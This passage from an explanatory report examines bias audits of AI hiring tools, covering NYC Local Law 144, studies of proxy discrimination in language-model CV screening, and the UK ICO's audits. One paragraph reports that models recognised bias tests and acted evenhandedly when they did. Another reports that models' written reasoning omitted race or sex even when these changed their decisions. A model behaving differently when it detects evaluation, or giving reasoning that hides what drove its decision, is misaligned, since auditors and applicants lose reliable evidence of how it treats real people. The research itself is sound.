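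But employers rarely set their cutoff at the median. An employer with hundreds of applicants may interview only the top tenth, and gaps between groups often widen towards the top. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the women's ratio at the median is exactly 0.8, the published audit would report that figure, even though their ratio among the top 10% of applicants is about 0.61.

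### Data and auditors

The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. These records can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If an employer supplies 200 of 20,000 records, or 1%, its own ratio could be far lower than the one it publishes. Pymetrics' pooled results hid shortfalls in individual positions in the same way.

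If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use any other data, called test data. DCWP set no standard for statistical significance or requirements for test data, in order "to allow for flexibility" in a new field. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. Auditors may not infer applicants' missing race or sex, so applicants who don't state them go into an "unknown" category that the calculation excludes.

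An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The first draft excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. The audit fee apparently doesn't count as a financial interest, since DCWP allows vendors to arrange audits of their own products. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

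*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### No pass mark and no test of validity

Employers must publish the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, the number of applicants in the unknown category and an explanation of the data. They must keep this summary online for at least six months after they last use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.33 from the "culture fit" example and keep using the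 tool without breaking Local Law 144.

In most of Groves and colleagues' interviews, auditors called the four-fifths rule (a threshold of 0.8) a flawed target that they still had to address because their clients cared about it.

The law also does not require evidence that a "culture fit" score measures anything. The closest requirement is that employers tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using a tool, which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Applicants may thus learn that software will rate their culture fit. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

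Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives an example of the kind of error that the law does not require auditors to look for. A reporter answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English.

Auditors can go beyond the required calculations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who conduct these audits, argues that purely mathematical views of bias are not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes. But an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for a broader audit, which might also uncover problems it would rather not know about.

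### Null compliance

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices about the tools from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the rule on audits. An employer for which no audit was found may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have put the report somewhere hard to find, or have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the results. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

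Employers also have a financial reason not to find out how their tools perform. One whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. One that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day counting separately. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more. (The law does not make clear whether the fine applies per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the maximum could be higher.)

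This incentive may partly explain why the published results looked good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. If employers with poor results tend to keep them private or decide that their tools are exempt, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made a much larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching over about 18 months, starting when the law took effect. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but much of that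 software may fall outside the law's definition.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one such ratio. Some of those low ratios would come from groups as small as the 17 women in the city's example.

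The low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not in comparisons of men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the rate for a group of non-white applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The quality of the data was a more serious problem. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some auditors who used test data had invented the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits contained no information about the product. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

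Readers often couldn't tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling data may allow this, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's report could easily believe that the figures describe JetBlue.

The auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

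Employers often left out information as well. The law requires them to state when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits. They could not identify the job in 62%, though the law does not require employers to name it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without archived copies, no one could check whether a tool had become more or less fair.

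Despite these gaps, some vendors and auditors drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One auditor issued "pass" judgements even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

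### How missing answers change the result

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

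Here "selected" and "applied" count the group's known members, and x is the number of unknown applicants. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 known Black applicants, another 50 applicants are of unknown race, and the highest selection rate for any group is 0.5. The published ratio for Black applicants is 1. If all 50 unknown applicants were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate would be 50 / 150, or 0.33, and the ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 100 / 150, or 0.67. Black applicants would then have the highest rate, and the group with a rate of 0.5 would have a ratio of 0.75. A published ratio of 1 could therefore hide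 a disparity against either group.

Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on these assumptions. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

The same method applies to the city's CV-screening example, in which 250 applicants, about 9% of the total, are of unknown race. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be between 0.51 and 1.27. If only about 38 were, in line with their share of the known applicants, it would be between 0.77 and 0.94. It would reach either end of that narrower range only if the tool treated all 38 the same way, so the true ratio is probably close to 0.84 unless people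 who withhold their race fare very differently from those who state it. In some real audits, half the applicants are of unknown race, which leaves much less reason for confidence in the published ratios.

### Enforcement

DCWP, which mostly enforces consumer and workplace rules, was not well prepared for this law. Its then commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints.

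The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score, and those who did complain might not have reached DCWP. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

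DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. DCWP had judged these cases without using its workbook for such checks or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Both reviews probably understate the problem, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, which left out any company that had failed to publish a required one.

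*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that itself conducts these audits, describes the city's response. DCWP saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

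DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These three recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that published nothing, and one of them is presumably the recommendation that DCWP accepted in part. The Comptroller found that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

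The department has since changed its overall approach to enforcement. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. In November 2026, WilmerHale told companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive investigations and advised them to inventory their automated hiring tools. It listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The department's new data division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. That case was about pay, and it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring audits. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

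### The case for a narrow duty

Defenders of the law can argue that the city had to start with something it could define. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* calls specifying an audit's definitions, standards and outputs "a herculean task". An impact ratio needs only counts of applicants, and federal agencies have used it since 1978. Requiring proof of validity would have drawn DCWP into unsettled disputes among psychologists, such as how well ability tests predict performance.

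The law also had some benefits. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* credits it with making employers account for how their tools treat actual job seekers. The law requires results for combinations of race and sex, which the first pymetrics audit left out. Outsiders could not have found the missing data, random scores and duplicated results if employers had published nothing.

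Some employers have avoided AI hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. As Wright and colleagues note, no law makes employers disclose the bias of human reviewers, so an applicant can't tell whether a recruiter would be fairer than the software.

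This defence is strong for validity but weaker for the law's other gaps. A city could have specified many of the parts that failed without settling any scientific dispute. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency in a standard format and keep old audits available, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. A city could also ban invented scores and require separate results for each job with enough applicants, at the cutoff the employer actually uses. It could treat validity like the impact ratio, by requiring employers to publish whatever evidence the vendor has that the score predicts performance, without setting a pass mark.

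## Proxies in CV screening by language models

New York's audits do not show which details of a CV affected a hiring tool's output. This is harder to determine when the tool is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because it processes the whole CV. Even if a vendor deletes the name, a club, a college or the wording can still indicate an applicant's sex or race. Researchers look for such proxies by changing one detail of a CV and scoring it again. In 2025 and 2026 they found that some models favoured white and male names, others favoured Black and female names, and others showed no measurable preference.

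### How a language model ranks CVs

An employer can use a language model to screen CVs in two ways. In one, the model converts the job description and each CV into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The software then ranks the CVs by how close their embeddings are to that of the job description. In the other, the employer gives the model the job description and a CV and asks it to assess the candidate. The model replies with yes or no, a score or an estimated salary. It can also rank several candidates.

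Pymetrics could list the 64 features its models used, but a language model has no such list because any word in the CV can affect the result.

A correspondence audit tests a language model in the same way as it tests employers. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote pairs of candidate profiles that matched in education, work history, age and sex, and gave one candidate a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They made four pairs for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings (24,024 pairs in total) and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

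A pair shows a preference only when the two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

Such a gap can be large or small depending on how many candidates the tool accepts. In a field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names, a gap of 3.2 points and an impact ratio of 0.67. If a model accepted 50% of applicants with Black names and 53.2% of those with white names, the gap would be the same but the ratio would be 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule.

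### How the direction of the bias varies

Early results conflicted. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues found favouritism towards women and minorities, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), while Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex, according to Gao and colleagues. Other studies found biases similar to those of human recruiters. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that three embedding models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). That year Hofmann and colleagues also found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Fairness instructions hid this bias only superficially.

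Newer models often favour Black and female names. Of the 13 that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' fairness training first overcorrected and then settled closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. But the researchers tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

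A preference for Black or female names is still discrimination, since Title VII protects white applicants and men too. An audit that looked only for harm to minorities could easily miss it.

### What a realistic prompt changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that whether a bias appears can depend on how the prompt describes the job. They swapped the names on real IT CVs and told the models not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps in four openly available models stayed below 2 percentage points. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, one model's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

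The researchers tried four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four versions, and 15 points with some combinations of model, prompt and instruction. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large without those phrases.

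Asking three commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which one model changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. An auditor who relied on this reasoning would therefore have found nothing wrong.

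Vohra and Ravikiran report the clearest null result. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models accepted about 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. In hiring rankings, the data rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four.

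The order of the list mattered at least as much as the candidates' names. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, whatever their name. If an employer uploads CVs alphabetically, this advantage could create a disparity between ethnic groups, because surname initials vary between them.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can tell when they are being tested. Given four identical CVs under four names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Because such a test reveals little about how a model treats real applicants, the researchers based their ranking results on sets in which the CVs also differed in quality. Without a hint, the models identified only about 2% of those sets as bias tests.

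This does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no description of the employer, and the earlier models had also looked fair with prompts of that kind. The newer models may be fairer, or the prompts may have been too plain to bring out a bias. Testing the newer models with the longer prompts would help to show which.

### More than a name

Details on a CV other than the name can also suggest a person's sex or race. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five language models estimated average salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

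The descriptive words caused a large part of this gap. When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptive words on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronoun raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where the effect of the name, title and pronoun was measurable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. If men and women tend to describe themselves differently, deleting the name would not remove the rest of the gap. However, a language model generated many of the phrases, and the researchers did not check them with human raters.

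A model that invites more women to interview could still produce these salary results, perhaps because its training data reflects real pay gaps. A bias audit that only counts invitations would not detect lower salary offers to women.

### Three ways to look for a proxy

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the pass mark is 60. On qualifications alone, half of each group would score 70 and half would score 62. The hiring tool deducts 5 points for a woman's name and 5 points for playing netball, which 60 of the women and 10 of the men mention. In both groups, the netball players are split evenly between the two scores.

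| What the tool sees | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CV | 50 | 95 | 0.53 |
| Name removed | 70 | 95 | 0.74 |
| Name and netball removed | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Removing the name helps 20 women, but 30 women still fail because of netball.

Comparing selection rates reveals the problem in the second row, since 0.74 is below 0.8, but does not identify netball as the cause. The comparison would miss the problem if the tool also gave women extra points for something else.

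An auditor can also try to predict the protected category from what remains on the CV. Guessing that netball players are women and everyone else is a man would be right for 150 of the 200 applicants. The auditor would get the same result even if the tool ignored netball, so this shows that netball could reveal an applicant's sex, but not that the tool uses it.

Changing a detail and rescoring the CV shows whether the tool uses that detail. Deleting netball changes the decision for 35 applicants, 30 women and five men. But the auditor has to think of testing netball. Swapping only names would show no effect in a tool that doesn't receive them. Language models make the test harder because scores can also change after edits with no demographic meaning, or when the same request is sent twice. The auditor therefore needs comparison edits, such as replacing one neutral hobby with another, to measure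 how much the score varies anyway.

Karvonen and Marks used this method to test a realistic proxy. They added membership of a college's alumni technology network to CVs without names. Some open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of texts, they compared a model's average activity for Black and white people to find a direction that corresponds to race. They then shifted the model's activity for every CV to the midpoint along that direction and scored the CVs again. The preference for the historically Black colleges shrank substantially, which suggests that the model had been using the college partly as a proxy for race. This is stronger evidence than a change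 in score alone, but the auditor needs access to the model's internal workings, which vendors who rent a commercial model usually lack.

### Separating the paths

Holding qualifications constant has a drawback. Real applicants from different groups differ in education and experience, and a name swap cannot show how much of a tool's disparity comes from these differences. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 CVs whose education, experience, names and home states follow US population statistics. They then divided the effect of sex or race on a model's score into parts:

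total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Yu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, job, CV format and protected category. They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. In 53 combinations, qualifications and proxies both had an effect. In 6, the direct effect of the protected category and the combined effect of qualifications and proxies largely cancelled, so a comparison of average scores would have found no difference.

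Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the CV neither stated the applicant's sex or race nor included a photograph. But a model that sees only the CV has to infer sex or race from something else in it. The researchers grouped detailed categories before the analysis, so part of the "direct" effect may be an effect of names that the broad groups failed to capture. They have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size.

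### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a proxy changed their own result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August, proposes a way to find out. The auditor divides the tool's inputs into merit features and protected ones, changes the protected ones to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the person again:

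shift = original score − score after the change

If the decision also changes, the software flags it for a person to review. In one example, a rejected record's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change, which was enough to pass.

Barach tested the method on US census and criminal justice data, not hiring records. In Adult, the census dataset, "advancing" meant earning more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset, COMPAS, concerns whether criminal defendants reoffend. Barach also trained the models and gave them race directly, along with sex and age in Adult, so the test did not involve finding a hidden proxy such as netball. The method identified changed decisions almost perfectly, but this is less impressive than it looks because it used the same two scores that define which decisions changed.

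In the Adult data, 8.0% of decisions changed. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to pass, while 7.1% went from pass to rejection, more than half of the original passes. One likely reason is that Barach treated people over 40 as disadvantaged, although older people tend to earn more. Reversing every flagged decision raised the women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the women's pass rate rose from 1.4% to 3.6% while the men's fell from 18% to 8%.

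The ratio stayed far below 0.8 because education and hours worked, which Barach had classed as merit, also differed between men and women. Barach therefore recommends using the method to choose cases for human review, not to correct decisions automatically.

### When a correlated feature is a qualification

Someone has to decide whether education counts as a merit or a proxy. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own division between the two is a normative choice. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a method that finds proxies in a program automatically, but assumes that a "normative judgment oracle" is available to decide which ones are acceptable.

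In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson asks what it means for an algorithm that receives only neutral features to use them as proxies for a protected one. Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) compares three kinds of answer.

On the first view, which is statistical, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected category. Suppose managers used to hire 60% of men and 40% of women, whether or not they played netball. In the pool described above, they would have hired 43% of netball players and 54% of everyone else. A model trained on these records without the applicants' sex would learn to score netball players lower. But netball makes no difference among women alone or men alone, so it is a proxy in this sense.

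This answer works less well for postcodes. An employer may find that people who live nearby stay in the job longer, and a short commute could have that effect whatever their race. The postcode would then not be a proxy for race, even in a city where discrimination had kept Black families out of the nearby districts.

Johnson defines proxies by their history, which covers that case. A feature is a proxy if it picks out certain people because of past discrimination against their group. It need not correlate with the group today, and if it doesn't, the statistical tests above could miss it. However, Hellman gives an example that this definition probably leaves out. An insurer forbidden to use genetic information might instead use membership of an online support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership looks like a proxy, but patients would join such groups even if nobody had ever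 discriminated against them.

The third answer depends on intention, as in US constitutional law. In 1979, when nearly 98% of veterans were men, the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts preference for veterans in state jobs was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because it would disadvantage women. By that standard, software trained on past data would almost never use a proxy, since nobody chose the feature in order to exclude anyone.

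Hellman argues that people use "proxy" in all three senses and that no fact about proxies shows which is right. In her view, calling a feature a proxy means saying that the law should treat its use like the use of race or sex itself. She also points out that Johnson decides whether an example involves a proxy by whether it feels morally dubious, so Johnson's theory may describe what people think should be forbidden.

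The requirements of the job often help distinguish a qualification from a proxy. Fluent Spanish on a CV correlates with ethnicity, but it is plainly a qualification for serving Spanish-speaking customers. If it changes an applicant's score for a warehouse job where nobody needs it, the tool may be using it as a sign of ethnicity. An auditor can check this by scoring the same CV for both jobs. Similarly, the employer in *Griggs* required a high-school diploma and lost because it could not show that the diploma was related to the work. Telling a qualification from a proxy therefore requires evidence that the criterion is valid for the job.

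### Whether the law requires these tests

New York's law requires none of the tests for proxies described here. No other audit mandate appears to require an auditor to swap names or rescore altered CVs, although some newer laws mention proxies. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) found no clear legal test for proxy variables in the United States. He suggests comparing the available tools and preferring the one whose combined inputs are least able to stand in for a protected category. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose separate tests of "proxy capacity" and "proxy use" for EU law. The first roughly corresponds to checking whether netball predicts an applicant's sex, and the second to checking whether the tool penalises netball.

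A correspondence test would be a practical addition to New York's audit. Applicants would not have to state their race, so the test would avoid the missing answers that weakened many of the published results. It assumes that changing a name changes only the applicant's apparent race, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses doubts that race can be isolated this way. The city would also have to specify the test closely, because if it required only a name swap with a plain prompt, a vendor could pass with a model that shows an 11-point gap once the employer adds its own company description.

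## How audits decide who belongs to a group

In a correspondence test, the auditor chooses which race each name will suggest. An auditor using real applicants' data has to find out their race and sex, which few CVs state. A vendor can ask applicants, who may not answer, or guess from details such as their names. Guessing produces errors and treats a name as if it revealed a person's race. In November 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported that several vendors of hiring tools had been guessing, and told them to ask instead. New York City also bars guesses from its bias audits, with one reported exception.

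### What the UK regulator found

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited several companies that develop or sell hiring tools, all of which had agreed to take part. Its staff read policies and technical documents and interviewed employees, so the findings describe how the companies tested for bias and don't measure bias in the tools themselves. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers CV scorers, games and programs that predict personality from language and tone in video interviews, but not emotion detection or generative AI.

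Many of the companies used the four-fifths rule as a minimum standard. To apply it, several estimated candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from the name and sometimes from the rest of the application. Some tools also used such guesses to search for candidates who might make an employer's workforce more diverse. One company let recruiters filter candidates in or out by their guessed gender and ethnicity. That company had not tested its search tool for bias, but an outside firm had, using only artificial data.

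The ICO mainly objected that companies generally could not show their guesses were accurate enough to reveal bias. The guesses worked only for broad groups such as "white", "Black" and "Asian", and companies could not estimate characteristics such as disability at all. A tool could therefore disadvantage a group without the bias test showing it, and very few companies had properly assessed that risk.

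The ICO also objected on legal grounds. UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, so a company needs both a lawful basis and a further legal condition to use it. The ICO also applies this rule to deliberate guesses at such data, but companies did not always treat their guesses this way. They also did not always tell candidates about the guesses, so someone called Lee, a surname common in both English and Chinese families, could have the wrong ethnicity on file without knowing it.

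The ICO concluded that guessed data "will not be adequate and accurate enough" for monitoring bias, and so will not comply with the law. This is too sweeping as a statistical claim, because rough guesses can still reveal a large disparity, although they are much less reliable near the 0.8 threshold.

### What the companies changed

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO told the companies that had been guessing to collect accurate information directly from candidates, and suggested an optional survey after recruitment. One vendor of game-based tests already ran such a survey and used the answers to make its training and testing data representative. It also ran a further check on the candidates who had not answered.

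Employers often have another source of data, the equality forms that new employees fill in. The ICO considers these more accurate than guesses, but warns that reusing them would probably break the rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The forms also leave out everyone the employer rejected, so an auditor could not calculate a selection rate from them alone.

Sapia.ai, which sells chat-based interviews, took part in the audits and described its changes in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment*. In late 2023 it stopped using candidates' names to infer sensitive characteristics they had not reported.

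It is less clear how fully the other companies implemented the ICO's recommendations. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented them. However, the ICO report describes follow-up checks on certain companies with significant outstanding risks, and says only that these companies had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations.

The ICO also asked whether the tools were accurate. One company had relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct, but said "better than random" would usually be too low a standard for a tool that makes decisions without a person. This is stricter than New York's law, which a tool that scores at random can pass. However, companies generally set their own accuracy targets and measured accuracy as agreement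 with expected results, which could be biased.

### The regulator's work since 2024

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on March 31, 2026, is based on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers that use these tools, and is not an audit. According to its section *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, most of the employers' tools asked candidates an optional demographic question at the end of the process, and employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. Asking candidates may therefore have become common, although employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most.

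The ICO's main concern had moved to decisions that no person meaningfully reviews. Many employers described their software as supporting human decisions when it was probably making the decisions itself. *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026) explains that UK law largely prohibited such automated decisions until February 5, 2026, but now permits them with safeguards, including a right to challenge the result. The old restriction still largely applies to decisions involving special category data, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A tool that automatically rejected people based on a guessed ethnicity would fall under that stricter rule.

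Some employers reviewed their results for bias every month. Another used a chat-based tool that gave each candidate a personality profile and a green, amber or red rating, but the ICO saw no evidence that the employer regularly checked these ratings for accuracy or bias. The employer also did not track how often recruiters offered jobs to people rated red. The ICO says it did not fully explore how accurate the tools were.

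The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations (*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026). DIGIT reports that all of them have committed to acting on the regulator's recommendations. The ICO's detailed guidance for employers, *Data protection and recruitment*, was still a draft in July 2026.

### How software guesses race from a name and address

An auditor without group labels cannot calculate an impact ratio. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) describes the choice between collecting the labels and inferring them. Outside auditors have the fewest options, because they cannot survey a company's users and only a few US states publish voter records that include race. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that, to prevent discrimination, the law bars organisations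 in some fields from collecting data on race. Analysts in those fields often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to infer race.

BISG starts with the racial makeup of the area where a person lives, taken from the US census. It then adjusts these shares by how common the person's surname is in each group:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | area) × P(surname | race) / [the same product, summed over all races]

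Suppose a surname belongs to 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people, and there are no other groups. The table shows the calculation for someone with this surname in two areas.

| | Area that is 30% Black | Area that is 80% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black: share of area × frequency of surname | 0.30 × 0.002 = 0.0006 | 0.80 × 0.002 = 0.0016 |
| White: share of area × frequency of surname | 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007 | 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0002 |
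| Probability that the person is Black | 0.0006 / 0.0013 = 46% | 0.0016 / 0.0018 = 89% |

If the auditor assigns everyone to their most likely group, this person is counted as Black in the second area but not in the first. The auditor can avoid this abrupt change by using the probabilities as weights, so that the person counts as 0.46 of a Black applicant in the first area and 0.89 in the second. Some names indicate a group more clearly. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), the method estimates that someone called Diaz in one Californian postcode has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

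The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to have a given surname wherever they live, which is often untrue. For example, Vietnamese surnames are more common among Asian Americans in Vietnamese neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out many of their rarer names. As a result, BISG tends to make more mistakes for some races than for others, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

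### How wrong labels change an impact ratio

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a job. The tool advances 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. The auditor guesses each applicant's race and is wrong about a random quarter of each group.

| Guessed group | Who is in it | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75 Black, 25 white | 30 + 15 | 45% |
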